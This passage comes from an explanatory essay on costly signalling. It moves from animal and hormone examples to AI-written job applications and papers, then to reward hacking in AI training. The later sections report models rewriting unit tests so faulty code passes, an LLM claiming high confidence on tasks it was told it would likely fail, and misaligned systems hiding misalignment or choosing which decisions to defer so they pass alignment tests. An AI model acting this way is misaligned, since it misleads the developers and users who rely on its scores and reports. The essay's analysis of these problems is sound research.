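The other method was to make each molecule last longer. Half of any LH in the blood disappears within 21 to 25 minutes, but half of any human CG takes between 11 and 462 hours to disappear, because CG has a protein tail that LH lacks. A hormone's steady level is proportional to its production rate multiplied by how long it lasts. Even with the shortest figure for CG and the longest for LH, an embryo could keep about 26 times as much hormone in its mother's blood by making CG instead of LH at the same rate. A similar tail evolved independently in horses, where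 LH leaves the blood 5.7 times faster than CG.

Once most embryos had these advantages, a high level of CG no longer indicated quality, and mothers' bodies could again select for it only by requiring more CG. McCoy and Haig think repeated rounds of this explain why human embryos now make so much.

The hormone figures are solid, but nobody observed mothers raising the standard. McCoy and Haig infer that history from the molecules and from differences between species. Pregnancy is good evidence for escalation but does little to explain why old preferences linger in mate choice. An embryo is tested once, by its own mother, so a mother who dropped the CG requirement would not cause anyone else to reject her sons.

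### Weak claws and empty gifts

Cheating is easier to observe in adult animals. A male fiddler crab has one very large claw, which he uses to attract females and to intimidate or fight other males. If he loses it, he can grow another. *Building a dishonest signal* reports that in the species *Uca vomeris*, the new claw is similar in size and considerably weaker, but still intimidates rivals. Backwell, Christy and colleagues (*Dishonest signalling in a fiddler crab*, 2000) thought that regrown claws were the first known dishonest signal that males commonly use both to attract mates and to fight.

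McCoy and Haig report that 44% of male *Uca annulipes* that lose the large claw grow a large but fragile replacement. In another species, *Uca mjoebergi*, about 7% of the males in one population had regrown claws, according to *Fiddler Crabs Use Dishonesty to Deter Rivals*, a summary of a 2008 study by Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell. The first figure is a share of males that lost a claw and the second is a share of all males in a population, so they do not show that bluffing is more common in the first species. Bluffing also has limits, because a male with a regrown claw tends to lose when he has to defend his burrow against an intruder with an original one.

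Regrown claws are good evidence of cheating but poor evidence of signal inflation. A crab gets a weak claw by accident, after losing a strong one, so weak claws cannot spread through the population the way a gene for redder feathers can. Cheats are also rare enough, at 7%, that rivals do well to trust a claw's appearance. Crabs with regrown claws look more like the minority of bluffers that Grafen and Johnstone expected in any stable signalling system.

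Nursery web spiders cheat more often. A male *Pisaura mirabilis* courts a female by offering her an insect wrapped in silk and mates while she eats it. Because the wrapping hides the contents, some males offer the remains of an insect they have probably eaten. Albo, Winther and colleagues (2011), in *Worthless donations*, opened 16 gifts that males were carrying in the field and found only an empty husk in 38% of them.

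They also tested whether worthless gifts fool females. They split 80 males into four groups of 20 and put them with females. Males in two groups had flies to offer, some of them enriched with protein. Males in the third had only worthless items (prey leftovers, flower heads or cotton balls), and males in the fourth had nothing.

| What the male offered | Males that mated | Matings after which the female kept the gift |
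|---|---|---|
| Protein-enriched fly | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Ordinary fly | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Worthless item | 12 of 13 | 1 of 12 |
| Nothing (fourth group) | 9 of 20 | – |

The thirteen males in the third row wrapped something worthless. Six others in their group courted without a gift, and only one of them mated. A worthless gift was about as good as a fly for getting a mating, and much better than nothing. But females did detect the worthless gifts, and the males who gave them had less time to transfer sperm, which would put them at a disadvantage if the female mated again. Albo and colleagues suggest that a female cannot judge a gift until she has fed on it for a while, so she can respond only after mating has begun.

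In a later experiment that McCoy and Haig describe, males offered worthless gifts in 58% of field trials and 85% of laboratory trials. The cheats were not in poor condition and gained weight. They also used more silk on worthless gifts, which hid the contents and kept the female busy for longer. By contrast, Albo and colleagues had found that males spent less time wrapping a worthless item (3.9 minutes) than a fly (5.3 minutes), but most of their males chose cotton balls, which already look like wrapped gifts. *Beyond the prey* (Pavón-Peláez, Franco-Trecu and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a different spider, *Paratrechalea ornata*, worthless gifts bring males as many matings as real ones, and matings of similar length, so females of that species do not seem to punish cheats with fewer or shorter matings.

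The 2011 experiment detected no harm to females that accepted a worthless wrapped gift. They laid as many eggs and lived as long as females that had eaten a fly. Each female received only one gift, and the loss may be greater for a hungry female or one that mates many times. If the loss is small, selection against the preference for wrapped gifts would be weak, so females could keep accepting them even if half are worthless.

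Comparing related species can help show how a signal changed. In the long-tailed dance fly, males bring food to swarms of females and prefer those with swollen abdomens, which should indicate well-developed eggs. But before joining the swarm, the females swallow air to inflate pouches on their abdomens, which hides how developed their eggs are. In a related species without pouches, abdomen size does indicate egg development. McCoy and Haig infer that the males' preference came first and that the pouches evolved to exploit it, which is the order of events the treadmill requires.

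In sea lampreys, a signal may have cycled between honesty and deception more than once. Larvae release a chemical that migrating adults follow, and males came to release the same chemical to attract females. McCoy and Haig think this began as a trick and became an honest sign of a male's size and condition. Males then evolved to produce up to 8,000 times as much of it, and small males have disproportionately large livers, where they make it.

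### When the signal gets cheaper to produce

McCoy and Haig conclude that honest signalling is not an equilibrium. This is compatible with Grafen's proof that an honest equilibrium can exist, because the two arguments make different assumptions about what males can change. A male in Grafen's model can change only how much he advertises, because the function that sets the cost of each tail length is fixed. The treadmill McCoy and Haig describe depends on males who change the cost itself.

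Suppose, as an invented example, that a male gains two extra chicks if a female chooses him, and that each centimetre of tail reduces a weak male's offspring by 0.1 chicks and a strong male's by 0.02. Females can then tell the two apart by accepting only males with tails at least 21 centimetres long. Now suppose a mutation that halves these losses spreads to every male.

| | Cost per centimetre, feeble male | Cost per centimetre, vigorous male | Length females require | Feeble male's net gain | Vigorous male's net gain |
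|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mutation | 0.10 | 0.02 | 21 cm | −0.1 | 1.58 |
| After it, same standard | 0.05 | 0.01 | 21 cm | 0.95 | 1.79 |
| After females raise the standard | 0.05 | 0.01 | 42 cm | −0.1 | 1.58 |

In the middle row, the tail is no longer an honest signal. Growing one is still five times as costly for a feeble male, but he gains by doing it anyway, so females learn nothing from it until they raise their standard. In the last row, the tail is honest again, but it is twice as long and costs each male exactly what the old one did. After five such mutations, females would have to require tails nearly seven metres long to learn what they once learned from tails of 21 centimetres. Grafen's equilibrium describes the first and last rows well enough, and the treadmill is the movement from one to the other.

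Harris (2024), in *The determinants of proxy treadmilling in evolutionary models of reliable signals*, tries to reconcile the two views by comparing how fast selection changes receivers' preference for a signal, signallers' investment in it and its marginal cost. One axis of his diagram shows how fast preferences change relative to investment, and the other shows how fast marginal cost falls relative to investment.

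The handicap models apply when female preferences change quickly and the marginal cost of signalling hardly changes. Females then soon learn to ignore a signal that inflates, and costly signals can stay honest because males cannot find a less costly way to make them. Harris adds that a treadmill could still start under these conditions if females perceive signals imperfectly.

When the marginal cost of a signal falls faster than males increase their investment in it, cost no longer restrains them. By the time a tail reaches the length at which growing it further would have been too costly, the marginal cost has already fallen. Even a costly signal then inflates as fast as males can enlarge it. The signals that last are those that males can hardly enlarge at all. A red deer stag's roar is such a signal once his larynx touches his breastbone, for as long as stags' anatomy stays the same.

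Selection for longer tails also favours growing them at a lower cost, since a male who grows the same tail at a lower cost has more offspring. The selection that keeps tails honest in Grafen's model therefore also favours removing the cost that keeps them honest. Embryos' signals lost cost in the same way, as gene copies and long-lasting molecules let an embryo reach a given hormone level with less effort. Evolution may take a very long time to find such a saving, but people can get one almost at once from a new tool, such as an AI system that writes fluent text.

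In Harris's remaining case, preferences change slowly compared with signals. Females keep responding to inflated signals for a long time, so the treadmill turns more slowly and signals are less reliable in the meantime. Wrapped spider gifts may be an example, if females lose little by accepting a bad one. Harris does not discuss what happens when preferences change slowly and costs also fall quickly, but his reasoning implies that signals would inflate and females would keep responding to them.

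His scheme builds on a computer simulation of mate choice by Harris, Daon and Nanjundiah (2020), in *The role of signaling constraints in defining optimal marginal costs*. They compared signals with different marginal costs, and limited how much signal any male could produce, whatever his quality, and how well females could perceive it. These limits determined the range of marginal costs over which a signal was informative. Suppose, for example, that no male can grow a tail longer than a metre and that females cannot notice a difference of less than two centimetres. If the marginal cost of length is almost zero, every male grows a full metre. If it is so high that the best male's tail is only one centimetre longer than the worst male's, females cannot tell them apart.

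In this simulation, when a signal's marginal cost is low enough, preference and investment drive each other up and the signal inflates. Females' preference for informative signals then favours traits whose marginal cost is in the useful range. This gives some support to Zahavi's view that a trait's burden affects whether it becomes a signal. Zahavi also proposed that signals inflate and are replaced by others as their costs change, though Harris notes that nobody had modelled this. The 2020 simulation keeps each signal's marginal cost fixed.

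The 2024 framework sketches such a model but does not solve it. It has no equations for calculating where one region ends and another begins, and Harris says a full model with falling costs is still needed. He also treats marginal cost as a single number, although it matters a great deal whose cost falls. In the example above, females could restore honesty because the mutation halved the cost for both kinds of male. If it had instead reduced a feeble male's cost to 0.02 chicks per centimetre, the same as a vigorous male's, any tail worth growing for a vigorous male would be equally worth growing for a feeble one. No standard, however high, would separate them, and females would have to find a different test.

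## What happens when a new tool makes a costly signal cheap?

Generative AI may have made good writing almost as easy for poor signallers as for good ones. Writing a cover letter for a particular job used to take time and some understanding of the job, so employers could learn something about the applicant from it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, applicants have been able to get such a letter in seconds from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes text on request. If the letter was a signal of the kind Spence described, we would expect letters to improve, and employers to learn less from them and look for other evidence.

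### Proposals on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. In April 2023 the platform added its own tool, which writes a proposal for paying members when they click a button.

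Galdin and Silbert had an LLM score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on whether the applicant had read and understood that particular job. The platform also recorded when each freelancer opened the job post and when they applied, which gave a rough measure of effort.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helped an applicant as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |
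| Rise in a hired worker's chance of finishing with five stars, per point of score | 1.7 percentage points | None |

Before ChatGPT, a given freelancer usually scored higher on proposals they spent longer writing, and freelancers who spent longer also did better work once hired. Even so, the average proposal took less than a minute and a half. Proposals written with the platform's tool had an average score of 11.9, and those that took longer scored lower. Perhaps the tool's text scored so well that editing mostly lowered the score.

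The proposals' scores varied more than before, but they no longer helped employers predict who would do the job well. Employers still gave the scores more than half their old weight. Employers may have been slow to adjust, or a small link may remain that the later sample of 1,659 hired workers is too small to reveal.

Other things changed too, including the average number of applications per job, which more than doubled. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the earlier data and simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers in the simulation hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These shifts are simulated, and the real ones were probably smaller because employers were still using proposals in 2024.

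*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) has a cleaner comparison, because only members on certain plans could use the platform's tool. It covers 5.8 million applications from eight months of 2023 and measures how closely the keywords in each letter matched the job post. Using the tool raised this measure by 1.3 standard deviations. Freelancers whose earlier letters were one standard deviation better tailored than average gained less than half as much from access to the tool as average writers did.

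After the launch, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52% overall, by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for other letters. Employers could not see who had used the tool, so freelancers who wrote their own letters also lost some of the benefit of tailoring them.

### Scientific papers

*Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined 21.36 million scientific abstracts and found that vocabulary became sharply more complex in 2024, while sentence structure became simpler.

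In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked whether readers could still learn anything from complex writing. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and flagged probable LLM use from the wording of the abstracts. Authors who started using LLMs posted between 36% and 60% more papers, depending on the repository. The researchers then measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, and checked which preprints posted since 2023 had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

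More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among papers with them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

If LLMs had simply made complex prose easy to produce, complexity should have become uninformative rather than a bad sign. One possible explanation is that authors who rely most on an LLM get the most elaborate prose and also have the weakest papers, in which case elaborate prose would be a cue that the author had done little work. The study cannot settle this because its detection method works on abstracts and misses authors who edit heavily, and because authors chose for themselves whether to use an LLM.

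Evidence from one journal supports the idea that heavy LLM use is a sign of a weaker author. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) analysed all 6,957 first submissions to the management journal Organization Science from January 2021 to February 2026, using software that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. Submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release. Editors rejected far more of the heavily AI-written ones without sending them to reviewers.

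| AI score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 44% | 12% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 39% | 13% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 57% | 6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 70% | 3% |

When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer made a significant difference to editors' decisions. This suggests that much of the gap in the table comes from differences between authors who use AI heavily and those who don't. The study does not closely replicate the reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found, because at this journal papers in plainer prose did better throughout the period, and AI text was harder to read.

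*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) is more favourable, finding that LLM assistance was not simply a marker of lower quality in 69,209 health informatics articles. The articles came from PubMed, a database of mostly published work, so in most cases editors had probably turned away the weakest papers. Gartenberg and colleagues also had data on the papers that editors rejected.

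### When the weaker applicant adopts first

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models how a writing tool can stop strong applicants from standing out. In the model, applicants know whether they are strong or weak. Employers see the quality of a letter but not how the applicant produced it. The tool's provider charges a membership fee and a price for use, and weak applicants need more effort to check and edit the text.

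Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing by hand costs a weak applicant 4 per unit of quality and a strong one 2. The tool has a membership fee of 6. After that, each unit costs 0.5 in usage charges, plus editing effort of 0.5 for a weak applicant and 0.3 for a strong one. Half the applicants are strong, and being taken for strong is worth 20 more than being taken for weak.

Without the tool, a strong applicant can stand out with a letter of quality 5, which costs them 10. Copying it would cost a weak applicant 20 by hand but only 11 with the tool. The tool saves weak applicants 3 per unit of quality, which covers its fixed cost at quality 2. It saves strong applicants only 1.2 per unit, so they keep writing by hand up to quality 5.

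| Quality of letter | Weak applicant's cost | Strong applicant's cost | Strong applicant's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| 20 | 26 | 22 | 4 |
| 25 | 31 | 26 | 5 |

The strong applicant's advantage shrinks between qualities 2 and 5, where only weak applicants use the tool. It then recovers slowly, because strong applicants also use the tool and spend less effort on editing. It returns to 4 at quality 20.

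All applicants may therefore send a letter of quality 2. Employers treat each of them as average, which is worth 10 to the applicant, so after the cost of the letter a weak applicant gains 2 and a strong one gains 6. A letter of quality 5 would not help a strong applicant stand out. It would cost them 6 more than the common letter but cost a weak applicant only 3 more, and Vaccari assumes that employers credit an unexpected letter to whichever type has the stronger incentive to send it. Only a letter of quality above 20 would convince employers, but it would cost a strong applicant at least 18 more than the common letter, and being recognised as strong is worth only 10 more than being treated as average.

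Vaccari's general condition for pooling has two parts. Let *x* be the quality at which weak applicants start using the tool, *κ* their cost per unit by hand, *π* the share of applicants who are strong, and Δ the value of being taken for strong instead of weak. *E* is what a strong applicant must spend, beyond the cost of the common letter, to reach the quality where the advantage has recovered. All applicants can send the same letter if

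*κx* ≤ *π*Δ and *E* ≥ (1 − *π*)Δ.

The first part means that a weak applicant gains more from the common letter than it costs (10 against 8 in the example). The second means that a strong applicant would gain less from standing out than it costs (10 against 18).

If only 30% of applicants are strong, some weak applicants won't send the common letter, because being treated as average is then worth 6 and the letter still costs them 8. About 64% of weak applicants send it. An employer who receives the letter can infer a 40% chance that the applicant is strong, rather than 30%, so the letter still carries a little information.

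Strong applicants can recover their advantage sooner if the tool can write only part of the letter. Suppose it can produce only the first 6 units of quality, and applicants must write the rest by hand. The advantage then returns to 4 at quality 7.4, *E* falls to 9.6, and pooling breaks down. Strong applicants stand out with a letter of quality 8. Employers learn exactly what they learned before the tool existed, but the letter now costs strong applicants 14.8 instead of 10, much as on McCoy and Haig's treadmill.

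Pooling also depends on the membership fee. In Vaccari's model, when several providers offer the same tool, competition drives the fee to zero and the price of use down to the cost of computing. Strong and weak applicants then both use the tool from the first unit, and strong applicants keep a small advantage in editing. Without a fee, strong applicants in the example could stand out again, but only with a letter of quality 20, at a cost of 16.

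As the model predicts, Cui and colleagues found that weak writers gained most from the tool and that employers also discounted letters written without it. Its prediction that applicants send identical letters fits less well, since scores on Freelancer.com became more varied. Real employers also face more than two types of applicant, and many applicants can use a free chatbot as well as a paid tool.

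### What employers and editors did next

Cui and colleagues found that employers on Freelancer.com relied more on reputation after the tool's launch, with the link between a freelancer's reputation score, which summarises past work and reviews, and the chance of a reply becoming 22% stronger. Employers who had hired before discounted tailored letters by about half, while newcomers discounted them by just over a quarter. In Harris's terms, these receivers changed their preferences quickly, within a month of the launch.

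This seems to have worked in one respect, since wages and the shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire and a completed project all stayed level. But those overall figures don't show whether employers were still hiring the best applicants. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the overall hiring rate falls by only 1.5% even though the ablest workers lose 19% of their jobs, so a market could become much worse at selecting the best workers without a visible change in the overall figures.

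Reputation is a reasonable substitute where it exists. In Galdin and Silbert's data, it still predicted five-star work after ChatGPT, when proposal quality no longer did. But about 84% of the freelancers who applied in the later period had never won a job on the platform. Galdin and Silbert also estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability that proposals used to reveal. School leavers and other newcomers to a labour market have even less of a record.

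Experiments on how well people judge AI-assisted applicants have had mixed results. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) report that employers and start-up investors judged applicants 4–9% less accurately when the applicants were given ChatGPT. Accuracy improved when the applicants came from non-English-speaking countries, perhaps because poor English had been hiding their expertise. *Labor market signals* (2026) describes two field experiments in which LLMs improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, without bringing more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters pay little attention to. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using LLMs placed more value on good human-written letters, but this helps only applicants whose letters they can recognise as human-written.

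Editors at Organization Science kept reading the papers and rejecting the weak ones, which apparently worked to some extent but took more and more time. Reviewers have started using the same tools. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports some AI involvement in more than 30% of reviews, and Gartenberg and colleagues found that heavily AI-written reviews focused more on theory and less on data. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on authors' reputations and universities, which would cancel some of the help LLMs give scientists who write in a second language.

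An employer could instead test applicants in person. Freelancer.com provides little evidence on this, since employers there did not interview for a larger share of jobs. Vaccari's model includes a supervised work trial in which applicants cannot use the tool and strong applicants have their greatest advantage. In the example, a trial hard enough to cost a weak applicant 20 would separate the two types without any letter. If a trial could cost a weak applicant at most 10, about one weak applicant in nine would still go through it and send the common letter.

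In the model, longer trials can also leave employers knowing less than before, because the tool's provider may respond by redesigning and repricing its product for weak applicants instead of strong ones.

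## Who is the signaller, and who pays, when an AI is trained on a reward?

Applicants on Freelancer.com differed in skill before writing their proposals, and each spent time or money on a proposal. Researchers have also applied signalling theory to AI training, where it is less clear that the signaller has a hidden quality or spends anything to send the signal.

### The evaluator as receiver

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, takes its definition of deception from the study of animal signals. A signaller sends a signal, and the receiver forms a belief in response and acts sensibly on it. The signal is deceptive if the action benefits the signaller and the belief differs from the signaller's own. The definition doesn't require an intention to mislead, so researchers can apply it to a model without settling whether the model has intentions.

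The survey describes some reward hacking as signalling, in which the model is the signaller and the reward function or other evaluator is the receiver, which responds with a high score. In one example, a model rewrites unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, so that faulty code passes. In another, OpenAI rewarded an AI system for points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and the system scored highly by circling the targets that gave points, never finishing the race.

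The unit-test case fits the definition better than the boat race does. A passed test is normally evidence to a developer that the code works, but after the rewrite it no longer is. In the boat race, the game added up the points correctly, and it is hard to see how a points counter could hold a false belief. The survey claims only that certain cases of reward hacking work as signalling.

After enough training, a model produces some outputs because of the effect similar outputs had on the evaluator, which makes them signals in the biologists' sense.

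### Hidden type and hidden action

Peacocks and Spence's workers differ in quality before they send any signal. Economists call this a problem of hidden type, or adverse selection. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates it with the economist George Akerlof's used-car market, where buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, so sellers of good cars leave. In a problem of hidden action, or moral hazard, one party is unsure what the other does after the deal, as with a project manager who works unsupervised. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) says that credentials, warranties and track records help to reveal a hidden type, while monitoring helps with hidden actions.

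Reward hacking during training is mostly a problem of hidden action. The same model can fix faulty code or rewrite the test, and the evaluator sees only that the test passed. Suppose that passing is worth 10, fixing the code costs 3 and rewriting the test costs 1 (cost is defined below). The model will then tend to rewrite the test. Grafen's condition compares two animals producing the same signal, but here there is only one signaller, so we need to compare two ways it can get the same score. The score is honest only if faking it costs the model more than earning it.

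The problem of hidden types returns after training, when a developer may have to choose between several finished models without knowing which will behave well. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) treats scheming by AI systems as a hidden-type problem when a model conceals its misalignment before deployment, and as a hidden-action problem when a deployed model acts against its user's interests unseen.

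*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses a case where the idea of a hidden type fits well. A user can do a task herself or pay a smaller fee to an AI agent that may fail. The agent knows its chance of success on each task and reports high or low confidence. Agents differ in ability, and some always report honestly while the rest maximise their fees. Truthful reporting is never an equilibrium for the fee-maximising agents. If users expected every agent to be truthful, they would blame bad luck when an agent failed after a confident report, so bluffing would not harm its reputation for honesty.

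The researchers then put an LLM in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that this reporting would eliminate 68% of the gains from delegating. The experiment tested how an already trained model responds to incentives in a game, so it is weak evidence of what a training reward would produce.

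### What does cheating cost a model?

A model that rewrites a test only receives a score, whereas a peacock can die from growing a tail he cannot support. Only two things in training act as signalling costs. The reward function may deduct points for some behaviours, and some behaviours are hard to reach through training because the model rarely produces them.

An invented example shows how much the rarity of cheating protects against it. Suppose developers train a model in rounds, each time only on its successful attempts. Honest attempts succeed 5% of the time and cheating always succeeds, but only 1% of attempts involve cheating at first.

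| Round | Share of attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| Start | 1% |
| After 1 | 17% |
| After 2 | 80% |
| After 3 | 99% |

If only one attempt in a million had been a cheat, the takeover would have come about three rounds later, once a training run had produced a cheat. A run with 10,000 attempts per round would probably go many rounds without one. Rarity therefore protects a reward mainly by preventing the first cheat. If honest attempts also came to succeed every time, the shares of honest and cheating attempts would stop changing, but the existing cheating would remain. A weak peacock with a long tail, by contrast, keeps losing chicks for as long as he has the tail.

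Other people may bear the loss instead. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) applies the term limited liability to agents that do not share all of their principal's losses. In one of its examples, an AI assistant estimates that a dissatisfied user will leave. If the user leaves, the process ends with no further consequences for the assistant, but the user may continue to suffer from a very bad answer.

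A model can still face a trade-off if it has limited resources. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that a model behaves as if it were dividing a fixed budget of effort between several aspects of quality, of which the evaluator measures only some. If the designers give an aspect the weight *w* and the reward gives it *r*, the model acts on the weight

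*λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w*

for a measured aspect and (1 − *λ*)*w* for an unmeasured one. The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, is how far the reward drives behaviour, as opposed to whatever the model has absorbed of the designers' real aims.

Suppose there is one aspect of each kind, all the weights are 1, and quality grows with the square root of effort.

| *λ* | Effort on the measured aspect | Effort on the unmeasured aspect | Value to designers, compared with the best split |
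|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 77% |

Wang and Huang prove that the aspects an evaluator doesn't measure get too little effort whenever *λ* is above zero. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed the same for employees in 1991. In signalling trade-off theory, a trade-off can keep an animal honest, but in this model the trade-off works against the designers, much as newborn marsupials may put too much of their growth into their forearms.

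The proof covers behaviour ranging from slight neglect of an unmeasured detail to outright fraud, so it makes some distortion look inevitable but gives little indication of how severe it will be. The severity depends on *λ*, which Wang and Huang propose to estimate by comparing a model's behaviour with and without evaluation.

### Who corrects the evaluator?

Wang and Huang call their result an equilibrium, but only the model adjusts in it. In a signalling equilibrium the receiver adjusts too, as peahens do when selection acts on their preferences. A reward function is not harmed by giving high scores to bad outputs, and it stays the same until somebody changes it.

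In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to compare outputs, fit a reward model that predicts their preferences, and then train the main model to score highly on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model can fit the comparisons well and still be a poor target. Training moves the outputs away from those that people compared, towards ones where the reward model's predictions may be wrong. The main model can end up producing repetitive, wordy or exaggerated text that the reward model scores highly and people rate poorly.

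Corrections to a reward usually come from outside the training process. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how a designer usually writes a reward, trains an agent, watches what it does and edits the reward by hand to remove unwanted incentives. The paper proposes using people's preferences to make these repairs more efficiently. But a single training run with a fixed reward resembles the worst case in Harris's scheme for animal signals, where preferences barely change while signals become easier to produce.

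Designers also have advantages over peahens, because they can change a reward quickly and look inside it. Wang and Huang suggest calculating how strongly a reward model responds to each aspect of quality and comparing that with how much the designers care about it. They expect gaming on the aspects that the reward overweights, such as length or agreement with the user.

They doubt that evaluators can keep up once models use many tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If each tool and each pair needs one check, and developers can do five checks per tool, they can do 50 of the 55 checks needed for ten tools (91%) but only 500 of the 5,050 needed for a hundred (10%). This estimate may be too pessimistic, since one test of the finished product can catch faults in many pairs at once.

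### Asking for help as a signal of alignment

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, looked for a costly signal that an advanced AI system could send. They started from the idea that an AI system, unlike an employee with their own interests, gets its goal from its designers, so in principle the two have no conflict. A conflict arises because the reward that designers write down differs from what they want. A system capable enough to plan around its overseers might then hide this difference or resist correction.

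They propose that such a system's willingness to ask for human input could show how well aligned it is. When a human overrules a system and substitutes their own choice, a badly aligned system loses more, judged by its own goals, than a well-aligned one. This is Spence's condition, with deferring to humans replacing education as the signal.

Suppose a system makes ten decisions, and being judged aligned is worth 5 to it. An aligned system would lose 0.1 on each decision it handed over to the human. A misaligned system would lose nothing on the eight decisions where it agrees with the human, and 6 on each of the other two. If the test is to hand over all ten decisions, the aligned system gains 4 by passing and the misaligned one would lose 7, so only the aligned one passes. But then the human makes every decision, and the system is of no use.

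Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield objected that a misaligned system could pass a less demanding test. If the overseers require it to refer only eight decisions out of ten to them, it can choose the eight it loses nothing by referring. They thought a more complex design might work if it took account of which decisions the system referred, as well as how many. The overseers would then need to know which decisions a misaligned system would gain most from keeping, which is much of what they hoped to learn from the signal.

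They could instead choose at random. Letting the human make a random five of the ten decisions has an expected loss of 0.5 for an aligned system and 6 for a misaligned one, so the test still separates the two. This is closer to auditing than to asking for help. The test also fails if passing is worth much more than 5. A misaligned system that expected to gain 50 from later freedom could hand over all ten decisions now and still come out ahead, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* counts this kind of patience as scheming.

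The human can also be the signaller. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human knows her own preferences and the robot does not. She communicates some of them, and the robot then acts, does nothing or leaves the decision to her. She has no incentive to lie, because the robot's only aim is to satisfy her preferences. Honeybees are in the same situation, but here it holds only because the model assumes from the start that the robot is aligned.

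### Raising the bar

The formal literature on strategic classification may be a better guide to reward design, because the evaluator in it anticipates gaming. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books that nobody would read. In the paper's game, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and a player called Contestant may then change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 2 more to Contestant than rejection, so Contestant makes the change only if it costs less than 2. Jury wants to judge people by their original features.

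Suppose that a book costs 0.1 and that the school wants only children from homes that began with 50 books or more.

| Books at the start | If the school requires 50 | If the school requires 69 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Buys 10 for 1.0, admitted | Would have to pay 2.9, rejected |
| 49 | Buys 1 for 0.1, admitted | Would have to pay 2.0, rejected |
| 50 | Admitted | Buys 19 for 1.9, admitted |
| 60 | Admitted | Buys 9 for 0.9, admitted |
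| 70 | Admitted | Admitted |

The higher requirement sorts the children perfectly. Every family pays the same price per book, but the families the school wants are closer to the requirement, so they pay less to meet it.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when the cost of moving from one state to another is roughly the difference between a number assigned to each. For general costs, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable in the worst case. On spam review data from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was partly wrong.

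The families with 50 to 68 books bear the cost of the school's accuracy. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden of a rule as the average cost that qualified people must incur to be accepted. It proves that, for a broad class of costs, an institution that improves on the rule it would use if nobody gamed it always increases this burden. In the school example, the cost for a family with 50 books rises from 0 to 1.9.

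The burden also falls unevenly. If some families had to pay 0.2 per book, those who began with 50 would have to pay 3.8 to reach the bar and would give up, even though the school wants their children, so the rule would sort children partly by wealth. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Using an assumed cost per point, they calculated that raising the lender's threshold widens the gap in burden between the two groups.

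As far as anyone knows, a model has no welfare at stake in this sense, but a stricter reward can still burden good outputs. If developers respond to bluffing by rewarding only answers with long justifications, a model that already had the right answer will also write a long one. Developers then pay for the extra computing, and users have to read the extra text.

### Making honest work the better investment

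Hardt and colleagues treat every change that people make in response to a rule as gaming, even though this would include a pupil studying for a test. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) distinguish gaming from effort such as studying in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* A student in their example divides a fixed amount of effort between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework answers from the internet. The teacher sees only the test and homework marks.

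| One unit of effort on | Test | Homework |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | +2 | +2 |
| Cheating on the test | +3 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | +3 |

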